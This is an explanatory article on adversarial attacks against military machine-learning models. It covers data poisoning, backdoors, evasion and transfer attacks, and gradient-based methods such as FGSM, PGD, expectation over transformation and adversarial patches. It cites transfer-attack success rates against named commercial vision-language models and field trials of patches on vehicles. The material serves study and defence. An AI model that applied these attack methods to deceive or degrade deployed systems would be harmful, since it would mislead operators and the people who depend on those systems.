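# Algorithmic countermeasures in military AI: protecting one's own models and degrading an adversary's

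## What is an algorithmic countermeasure?

An algorithmic countermeasure protects one's own machine-learning model from interference or makes an adversary's model fail. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following handwritten rules. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in drone video, steer weapons and sort intelligence. The operator is the side that uses a model, and the attacker is the side that tries to make it fail. In a war between two modern armies, each side will usually be both.

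According to *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a briefing from the US Army Cyber Institute, algorithmic countermeasures often have the same goals as traditional ones, such as escaping detection, but engineers design them specifically to defeat AI. The briefing uses the term "adversarial AI", while Chinese military writers speak of "counter-AI warfare".

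### Training a recognition model and using it

Suppose a drone is filming a truck on a road behind the front, and software has to pick the truck out of the video. To build that software, the operator collects many images, and people mark the vehicles in each one and label them, for example as "truck" or "tank". A training program feeds the model an image, compares the model's answer with the human label, and computes the loss, a number that increases with the size of the error. It then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings (its parameters, or weights) to lower the loss, and goes on to the next image. After enough rounds, the answers mostly agree with the labels. The operator tests the model on images that were not used in training and then puts it on the drone, where it processes new, unlabeled images. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls these two periods the training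 stage and the deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

An image-recognition model works out for itself which colours, patterns and textures go with which label. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explains this in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 report from Ukraine. For Russian vehicles, forest-green paint and the letter Z would be obvious cues. A model can therefore find trucks quite well while relying on features that a soldier can change with paint. Some of this narrowness is deliberate, because a force that trains a model on military buses does not want it to pick out school buses too, De Cubber points out.

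Recognition models come in two main kinds. A classifier takes a whole image and returns one label, so it answers the question "what is this?" A detector also has to answer "where is it?", and it has to do so for an unknown number of objects. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) sets the task out formally. For an image $x$ the detector returns a set of pairs

$$\{(b_i, c_i)\}_{i=1}^{M}$$

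where $b_i$ gives the coordinates of a box around object $i$, $c_i$ is its label from a fixed list of categories, and the number of objects $M$ differs from image to image. The loss has two parts to match, one for boxes that fit badly and one for wrong labels.

The drone over the road needs a detector. NIST rates detectors as harder to fool than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat the labelling in many boxes of different sizes at once, and a physical disguise must keep working as distance, angle and light change. But a detector usually discards any box whose confidence score falls below a set threshold, so the attacker can hide the truck by pushing that score below the threshold, without making the truck look like something else.

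### Where military models sit

Most of the models that matter in combat process sensor data, run on board weapons and vehicles, or support decisions at headquarters. Those that process sensor data find and identify vehicles, ships and aircraft in imagery, or separate radio signals from noise. Those on board weapons and vehicles navigate or track a target. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, describes drones that find their position without satellite navigation by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. At headquarters, decision-support systems combine reports from land, air, sea, space and computer networks into one picture and suggest what the enemy may do next. A commander still decides, but the software has already put forward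 some options and left out others.

All three systems can process the same truck. A detector draws a box around it. If the operator chooses to strike, a tracker keeps the box on the truck while the drone dives. Meanwhile, a decision-support system combines the sighting with several hundred others from the same week and reports that a brigade seems to be moving. An error by the detector carries over to the other two systems, and the commander sees it as one point on a map, several steps removed from the original image.

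Attackers can also mislead decision-support systems through text. Bastian gives the example of software that reads public posts to help analysts follow opinion in a foreign population. An attacker can insert spaces, delete characters or swap in look-alike letters, which a human reader barely notices but which make the model misread the text.

### Why attack and defence use the same knowledge

The operator of that text-reading system would normally respond by producing many such altered posts, labeling them correctly and training the model on them. Bastian credits this with an 83% reduction in attacks, compared with 74% for checking the text for misspellings and similar damage. The altered posts used for training are themselves attacks, so whoever can write them for the operator could also use them against a foreign system.

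Across the field, the same methods serve both attack and defence. Much of the research on attacks assumes an attacker who knows everything about the target, which is rare in war. NIST says the main reason for studying this case is to test a system against the worst adversary and to judge proposed defences. Chinese firms sell software, marketed as defence, that generates inputs to fool a customer's own models. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) observes that such tools also improve the ability to attack an opponent's models. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that if the United States plans to corrupt an adversary's training data, it must expect parallel efforts against its own. In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nick Wager of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency called the weakness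 of autonomous systems "as much opportunity as that is vulnerability".

Protecting one's own model and degrading an adversary's are not equally hard. An operator can examine its own model in full and run millions of trial attacks on it. An attacker often has to guess how the model works, but needs to find only one usable weakness among all those the operator has to worry about.

### How attacks differ

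Attacks can be classified by whether they act during a model's training or after it. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagine an army that knows foreign satellites and drones are photographing its armoured vehicles. In peacetime, it paints a red star on every vehicle it expects them to see, so the foreign model learns to identify the army's armour by the red stars. In war, the army leaves the stars off, and the model fails to recognise its vehicles. The army could also put stars on civilian cars and draw fire onto them. An evasion attack changes the inputs to a model that has already been trained. In the same article, an army that knows the model learned from tanks in desert colours repaints its tanks woodland green.

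Poisoning and evasion require the attacker to control different things. Poisoning requires influence over training data, perhaps years in advance. Evasion requires only influence over what passes in front of the camera, which every truck driver has. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the attacker needs both kinds of influence.

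Some attacks on a model in use aim to learn about it rather than mislead it. An army could send out several types of vehicles and note which ones draw a response, until it knows roughly what the model classifies as a threat. It can then plan a better evasion attack.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, for instance because spies stole the code or because the operator built on open-source parts that the attacker has identified. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, as with a captured drone whose software still runs. NIST uses "grey-box" for the range in between. Bastian adds a "hidden box" for an attacker who has no access to the model at all and can only guess how it works. Most truck crews are in this position because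 they can't test paint schemes against the enemy's drone.

They still have some chance of success, because an attack computed on one model often works on another, which is known as transfer. In an experiment that Bastian reports, researchers trained two face-recognition models of different design on separate parts of one public photograph collection. They treated one as the deployed system and the other as the attacker's stand-in, computed small changes to the images using only the stand-in, and fed the altered images to the deployed model. Its performance dropped substantially over 100,000 image pairs. The attackers in this test had photographs from the same collection as the target and could feed digital files straight into it, so the result overstates what a truck crew could do. But military models may also be derived from public ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for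 Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested freely available models on military scenes, both as they came and after further training on civilian drone footage. If an operator starts from one of these models, the attacker can download it too.

Attackers also want different errors. The truck's crew wants the detector to miss the truck. Elsewhere, the same army may want the detector to report a truck that isn't there, so that the drone attacks a plywood decoy. An attacker may also want the detector to mislabel what it sees. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for NATO's air power centre, gives the examples of a weapon that takes a friendly combat vehicle for an enemy one and a system that takes a fighter jet for a bird. Or the attacker may try to undermine the operator's trust. If a detector flags forty trucks in a day and thirty turn out to be haystacks,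 its users will start to ignore it, even when it is right. NIST's taxonomy sorts aims more abstractly, into wrong outputs, loss of timely and reliable service, and leaks of private information. It has no separate category for lost trust, presumably because that damage is to the users rather than the system.

### Where the borders run

As a workable test, a countermeasure is algorithmic if the attacker makes the model give a wrong answer even though the sensor works, the data arrive and the computer runs.

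Jamming fails this test because it blocks the radio link between drone and pilot but leaves the recognition model as good as it was. A drone that carries its model on board may not even need the link. Hacking or bombing the computers also fails, and NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI to ordinary cybersecurity. Military writers often use a broader definition. The Chinese concept that Defense One describes targets data, algorithms and computing power, and includes missile strikes on data centres. That range is sensible for a planner choosing targets, but it covers almost anything an army could do to a computer. Hacking and algorithmic attacks can also overlap, as when an intruder breaks into a network to alter training images.

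Algorithmic countermeasures most closely resemble ordinary camouflage, which is designed to fool the human eye, though a net that hides a truck from a pilot may also hide it from a detector. The purest algorithmic countermeasures fool the model but not people. Business Insider quotes an episode from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot that a Pentagon research agency had trained to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along giggling under a cardboard box, and one carried fir branches and pretended to be a tree. The robot detected none of the eight because it had learned from people walking. The black-and-white stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026 are another example. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a human can easily see through the disguise, while a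 classifier would need retraining on thousands of striped vehicles. This is his expert judgement, and the RFE/RL report includes no measurement of the stripes' actual effect.

Some cases can't be settled by any definition. An inflatable tank with a heater inside, for example, may be labeled "tank" by both the detector and the analyst who checks the image. Defense One recounts a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the Red commander scattered decoy guns and imitation unit signatures over the range. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at false targets, Blue's guns gave away their positions by shooting, and Blue lost more than half its fire units. The account does not separate the software's errors from the officers'. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that decoys should now target the automated chain of sensing and classification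 as well as the commander. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and founded a company that develops decoys, presents the effect on classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

The label for the inflatable tank matters less than whether it fools people as well as the model. A person looking at the picture can catch the error if the decoy fools only the model. If it fools both, a second look at the same picture adds little, and the operator needs a different kind of sensor or a source on the ground.

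### The precedent of electronic warfare

Militaries have fought a similar contest before, over radar and radio. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* traces it through the night bombing of the Second World War. German bombers found British targets by flying along radio beams, which a British unit disrupted from November 1940. Germany then built chains of radars to guide its night fighters. In December 1942 British aircraft began jamming these radars with a transmitter called Mandrel, and the Germans had to start a long programme of moving them to other frequencies.

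The nearest ancestor of an algorithmic countermeasure is Window, strips of foil that British crews first dropped over Hamburg in July 1943. The strips were cut to half the wavelength of the German radars and returned an echo like an aircraft's. Unlike a jammer, Window left the receivers working, and the echoes were real, but nobody could tell which of them were bombers. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the British had held it back for fear that the Luftwaffe would copy it, and the Germans had shelved the same idea for the same reason. British losses fell sharply after Hamburg. The Germans then reorganised their defences, partly by tracking the bombers' navigation and jamming equipment, and by early 1944 British losses were higher than ever before. O'Dell dates the next British recovery to that April.

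The parallel with electronic warfare breaks down in one respect: the victims of electronic warfare generally knew that something was wrong, whereas a misled model may give no sign of it. On Mandrel's first night, a German night-fighter diarist recorded heavy jamming and wrote that controlling the fighters was almost impossible. But in a well-known laboratory demonstration that Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell describe, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no change, and the model labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

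## Why can a recognition model be fooled?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presents the altered panda photograph and explains, using little more than multiplication, why it fools a recognition model. The photograph is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. No pixel changed by more than about one of the 256 brightness levels that an ordinary image file can store.

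### How small changes add up

The simplest possible recogniser multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixels, its score is

$$w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose a positive score means "truck" and a negative score means "no truck". An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ adds a pattern $\eta$ to the image, and the score becomes $w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$. To raise it as far as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. Every pixel then pushes the score in the same direction:

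$$\max_{|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels gives the model 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and each pixel changes by $\varepsilon = 0.02$, about five of 256 brightness levels, then one pixel moves the score by only 0.0002. Changing all 10,000 pixels, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 2. A truck that scored 1 now scores −1, and the model misses it.

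Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by $0.0002 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.02$. The chosen pattern moves it a hundred times as far. This ratio is $\sqrt{n}$ for an image of $n$ pixels, so it would be a thousand for a million pixels. A model can therefore work well on grainy images and still fail on a chosen pattern no stronger than the grain.

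Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, which made the changes to the images easy to see, although people could still read the digits.

### From one step to many

A deep network has many layers, so an attacker can't read each pixel's effect from a single list of weights. The attacker instead computes the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and uses it to change the image in a way that raises the loss. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but to adjust the weights, which the attack leaves unchanged.

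Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already found such changes in deep networks by searching for the greatest prediction error, but their search was slow. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 needs a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $y$ the correct label. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss, then changes it by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. With $\varepsilon$ again at 0.25, this made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

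The gradient is only accurate close to the starting image, so one large step can miss the worst point within reach. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for a repeated version, projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker takes a small step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient of the loss $L$ at the new image and steps again. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ keeps the total change within $S$, the set of changes the attacker allows, by moving any pixel past the limit back to it. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for the wanted label instead of raising it for the right one.

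Repeating the attack step makes the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained to resist attack, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack and 45.8% after twenty steps, so a test that stops at one step makes a model look safer than it is. They also started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Both formulas are old, but attacks published in 2026 still build on the same signed step.

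### Attacking through a stand-in

Without access to a model's internals, an attacker can't compute its gradient directly and usually has to design the attack on another model and rely on it transferring. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed such transfer between networks trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an image in a direction that misleads one model tends to mislead others. They tested a simple linear model on images altered to fool a deep network. When both models misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

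An attacker who can submit inputs to the target can build a stand-in for it by sending in images, recording the labels that come back and training another model on those labels. The attacker then computes the attack on the stand-in. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports success rates of 96% and 89% against models hosted by Amazon and Google, after 800 queries each. The stand-in can be a different type of model from the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), deep networks and logistic regression (a simple linear method) could each stand in for every type of model tested except decision trees.

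An attacker who computes an attack on a substitute model may achieve almost nothing if they guess wrongly how the other side trained the target. Mądry and colleagues ran a seven-step attack three times against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist such attacks, changing only the model on which they computed it. The attack cut accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the target itself and to 64.2% when computed on a second copy with the same resistant training. When computed on a copy with ordinary training, it left accuracy at 86.0%, barely below the figure for clean images.

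### Do current models still have the weakness?

Image changes computed on one model can also fool others. Most of the recent evidence concerns vision-language models, which take in an image and a question and answer in words. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of each image in turn and asked an open model to describe the rest, to find which regions mattered most to the description. They then used eight public image-processing networks to compute changes, concentrated in those regions, that would make the picture pass for a different one. Without querying the target models, the attack succeeded on 93% of images with OpenAI's GPT-5, 81% with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, about three times the change in the worked example.

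However, an attack counted as successful even if the model's description only loosely resembled the wanted picture. When the description had to contain or imply all three keywords for that picture, the success rate was 19% for GPT-5 and 10% for Claude. Attacks also don't always transfer well, since several older ones scored below 10% on all three models.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed that the gradient changes almost completely when the attacker shifts the view of the image slightly, so they averaged the gradient over many overlapping crops. Their attack on newer models succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

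It is less clear whether newer models are harder to fool. Both teams also ran an earlier attack called M-Attack, which succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. With Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Differences between the teams' set-ups may explain part of these differences. Within a single test, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that one attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% on two small GPT-5 models.

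The weakness affects models that describe pictures as well as those that draw boxes around vehicles. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) shows that an attacker with full access to the internals of one open model, Florence-2, can alter images to mislead it in both captioning and object detection. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists tracking and speech recognition among the other affected tasks.

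### From pixels to objects

In all these tests, the attacker edited the digital image itself. A truck crew can change only the truck, and its image also varies with camera angle, distance, light and noise. Patterns computed for one fixed image often stop working after even slight changes of this sort, which for a while suggested that real systems might be safe.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made those variations part of the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered surface $x'$ that works on average over a whole range $T$ of viewing conditions:

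$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Each $t$ is one way of seeing the object, such as from the left, in dim light, at a certain distance. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen wrong label $y_t$. The second penalises visible differences from the original surface $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. At each step, the computer draws a batch of random views, renders the object in each, averages the gradients and adjusts the surface colours. The range of views also covered camera noise and the 3D printer's colour errors.

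The researchers printed a turtle this way, with "rifle" as the randomly chosen target, and photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball designed to look like an espresso to the classifier as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. The wider the range of viewing conditions the attack must work under, the more the attacker must change the object's surface. The researchers also had full access to the classifier, which was public.

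Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on subtlety. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to mislead a vision model when it appears in the scene. They optimised theirs over random backgrounds as well as random positions, sizes and rotations:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after transformation $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the wanted label. Since the result doesn't depend on the scene, one person can compute a patch and others can print it. A classifier that labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence changed to "toaster" with 99% once the sticker lay beside the banana. An ordinary picture of a toaster worked far less well.

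The patch works because a classifier must give a whole image one label, and that label goes to the most conspicuous thing in it. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was and still find everything else. Hiding a truck from a detector therefore requires a different objective, such as a low confidence score for the truck's box. Their patch also had to be larger to fool models they had not used to compute it. It fooled an unrelated phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

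### Why does the weakness exist?

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed near-linear behaviour in high dimensions, as in the worked example. The success of their one-step attack supports this, because the attack should work only if the network responds to small changes in a roughly linear way. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how a network's output changes along a straight line away from an image, and found more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions. That rules out strict linearity around each image. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that many small effects add up, since the output can rise steadily even if it bends many times.

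Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the model is picking up something real. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people ignore. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

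$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so the model also learns features that pass the first test and fail the second.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it imperceptibly until a standard model classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on normal, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, the network reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong labels were picked at random. In a second version, all images of one class got the same wrong label, so that anything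 visible would steer the network towards a wrong answer. It still got 43.7% right. This second result is stronger evidence that the network learned from the imperceptible changes, because some visible clues can leak into the random version.

This account also explains transfer, since models trained on similar images pick up similar faint patterns. But it may be incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher built adversarial examples that don't use such features, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are truly useful.

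Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that models can be fooled because they are trained on too few examples. They studied an artificial problem with two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, where a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. To learn one that also withstands a change of $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, any method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. They also trained a network on real photographs to resist attacks. It resisted nearly all attacks on its training images but only 47% of those on new images, a gap consistent with too little data. However, the theorem covers only the artificial problem, and in a second artificial problem, where each coordinate was either on or off, a simple threshold removed most of the need for extra examples.

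A newer proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one also slightly activates others. An attacker can nudge many features at once so that the overlaps add up, as the pixels did in the linear score. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found in toy networks that more overlap made attacks easier and that training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but isn't the only possible cause.

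*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this to the features account. Elimadi made 70 of the 100 features in a toy data set fragile, and a network trained to resist attacks dropped exactly those 70. But the fragile features were also designed to be thirty times weaker than the rest, which partly explains the match.

These explanations are compatible, but the practical consequences depend on which matters most. If the main problem is too little training data, an operator with few pictures of foreign vehicles is at a disadvantage but can improve the model by collecting more. If the main problem is that the model relies on faint patterns that really do predict the label, more pictures of the same kind will contain the same patterns, and an enemy with similar pictures can train a good substitute for the model.

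### Failure without a computed attack

A model can also fail without a computed attack, when the data it receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. The Marines who hid under the cardboard box relied on it, as did the army that repainted its desert tanks green. Snow or a new camera can also cause it, with no enemy involved.

Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and counted any answer given with more than 50% confidence as an error. The network erred on 98% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 93%. Linearity explains this too, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so the model can be most confident about inputs least like those it was trained on.

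The noise in that test replaced the whole image. In the worked example, faint noise added to a normal image hardly changed the score, and only a pattern matched to the weights changed it much. A computed attack depends on that match. Distribution shift requires only images that differ enough from the training images, but the attacker usually can't predict what the model will answer. The operator can counter a new paint scheme by collecting pictures of it and retraining, whereas an attacker with a good stand-in for the model can compute a new pattern against the retrained model.

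A patterned vehicle may escape detection because its pattern was computed to fool the detector, or because any similar pattern would have worked. To find out, a tester can paint a second vehicle with an arbitrary pattern of similar size, colours and contrast. If the detector misses both equally often, computing the pattern gave no advantage.

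## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

The most detailed public test on military tasks comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies. They found such attacks hard to design and carry out, and often less effective than cheaper tricks that involve no AI.

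Zhang and colleagues imagined an operator, Blue, searching for a valuable object belonging to Red. Blue has cameras, radar, and receivers that pick up radio communications. These produce far too much data for people to go through, so software sifts it and analysts check whatever the software reports. Red succeeds if the software never reports the object. The researchers let Red change only physical things, such as the surface of a vehicle or the signals it transmits, because an intruder inside Blue's network could do more damage in other ways.

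They left out decoys, so their conclusion doesn't cover attempts to make a model report a truck that isn't there. They also worked with small models built from public parts and with the attack methods of 2022.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

The first experiment measured how much each piece of knowledge about a model helps an attacker. The team trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10's small photographs until it labelled 73% of new images correctly. They then attacked it five times with the one-step gradient method, giving the attacker different knowledge each time. An attacker without the model's weights had to train a stand-in model and rely on the attack transferring to the original.

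| What the attacker knew | Accuracy left after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy gave this model very little protection. An attacker who knew nothing about it was only ten percentage points less effective. When the researchers also blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, the classifier's accuracy recovered to just 20%.

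A military model might be harder to attack blind than the classifier in this test. The attacker here could alter every pixel of a digital file, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stand-in closely resembled the target because CIFAR-10's pictures are so alike. The classifier also hadn't been trained to resist attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network to do so, an attack computed on an ordinarily trained copy barely affected it.

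The team tried two defences, and both had drawbacks. The first was for Blue to train several models and keep spares in case a spy steals the one in use. But when the researchers split the training data among three models, each was weaker, and the black-box attack cut their accuracy to between 10% and 12%. The second was to scramble the pixels of every image in a way that Red can't easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective, but it also lowered the classifier's own accuracy by 20%.

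### From the image file to the desert

In the second experiment, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler, with and without adversarial patches, around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it. They attacked three detectors, which they had trained further on satellite images, photographs taken from aircraft, and drone pictures of a Humvee. The attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors.

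Before flying, the researchers pasted the patches into digital images, where they cut the detectors' mean average precision to nearly zero. This is the usual score for a detector, and it combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A lower confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The score therefore averages the precision $p_k(r)$ over every level of recall $r$, and then over all $K$ categories of object:

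$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\int_0^1 p_k(r)\,dr$$

The team gave its figures in a separate technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). A perfect detector would score 100%. The larger of two patches cut the score from 45% to 0% for the detector trained on aircraft photographs, and from 71% to 2% for the one trained on Humvees. A random pattern of the same size cut the first detector's score to 27% and left the second detector's at 71%.

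These figures overstate how well the patches hid objects. The Humvee detector's average recall fell only from 77% to 73%, so it still found most of the Humvees. Its precision fell sharply because the patch made it draw many false boxes.

The patches barely worked when filmed from the air. The team printed them on sheets 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route, and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). In one RAND paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the patches made the detectors split the Jeep into two objects at about 100 feet (30 metres) and had no effect from higher up. An analyst who saw two boxes on one Jeep would still know that a vehicle was there. In the other, Hartnett and colleagues report no frame in which the patches worked as intended. They may have applied a stricter standard, since they wanted the detectors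 to report false objects on the patch and miss real ones around it.

Distance explains much of the failure. An object of width $L$ at distance $d$ spans

$$L_{\text{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Suppose the drone had a wide lens covering 84°, which is common on small drones, and recorded video 1,920 pixels wide. Then $f$ is about 1,070, and a 1.2-metre patch spans 43 pixels from 30 metres but only 11 from 120 metres. The team had computed its patterns at 160 or 320 pixels a side, so the camera would blur most of the detail into a few coarse blocks.

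The printed patches were also much smaller relative to the scene than the digital ones. Each pixel of the satellite images covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would be about 48 metres wide on the ground, forty times as wide as the printed one. In one digital example, shrinking the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size made the attack fail. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Red might need patches at least as large as football fields, which would rule out using them on moving vehicles.

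However, the team could have used a better patch for hiding a Jeep. It computed its patches to raise the detector's total error, mainly by creating false boxes, and put them on the Jeep to film them against many backgrounds. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that this would make no sense for someone trying to hide the vehicle. The team also computed all but one of the patches without the random changes in size, angle and light that had made the turtle work from many viewpoints. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a standard patch fails from 120 metres, but weaker evidence about what a specialist with a year to prepare could do.

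### Stronger results on aircraft and cars

Dutch researchers had reported much larger effects on aircraft, in work that involved the country's defence ministry. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), they placed patches on aircraft in overhead images and tested the YOLOv2 detector. A patch a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the box around the aircraft cut average precision to 37.8%. A random-noise patch of the same size left it at 94.0%, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern. A larger patch beside the aircraft worked less well, lowering average precision to 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise.

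These patches were only digital. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect but hadn't tested one. RAND's patches had also done well at the digital stage.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues in Adelaide printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and put them on the roofs of three cars. They filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They recorded 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without, then compared the detector's objectness scores, which measure its confidence that a box contains an object. With a patch on the roof, a car's average score fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the place and the light.

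A lower score doesn't always hide the car. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector discards boxes below 0.5, cutting the score to 20% of its normal value leaves 0.18 and the car goes undetected, but cutting it to 75% leaves 0.67 and the car is still detected. The outdoor test also lacked a control. In the digital part of the study, random patterns had cut the scores by 22% to 51%, so some of the effect outdoors may have come from covering the roof.

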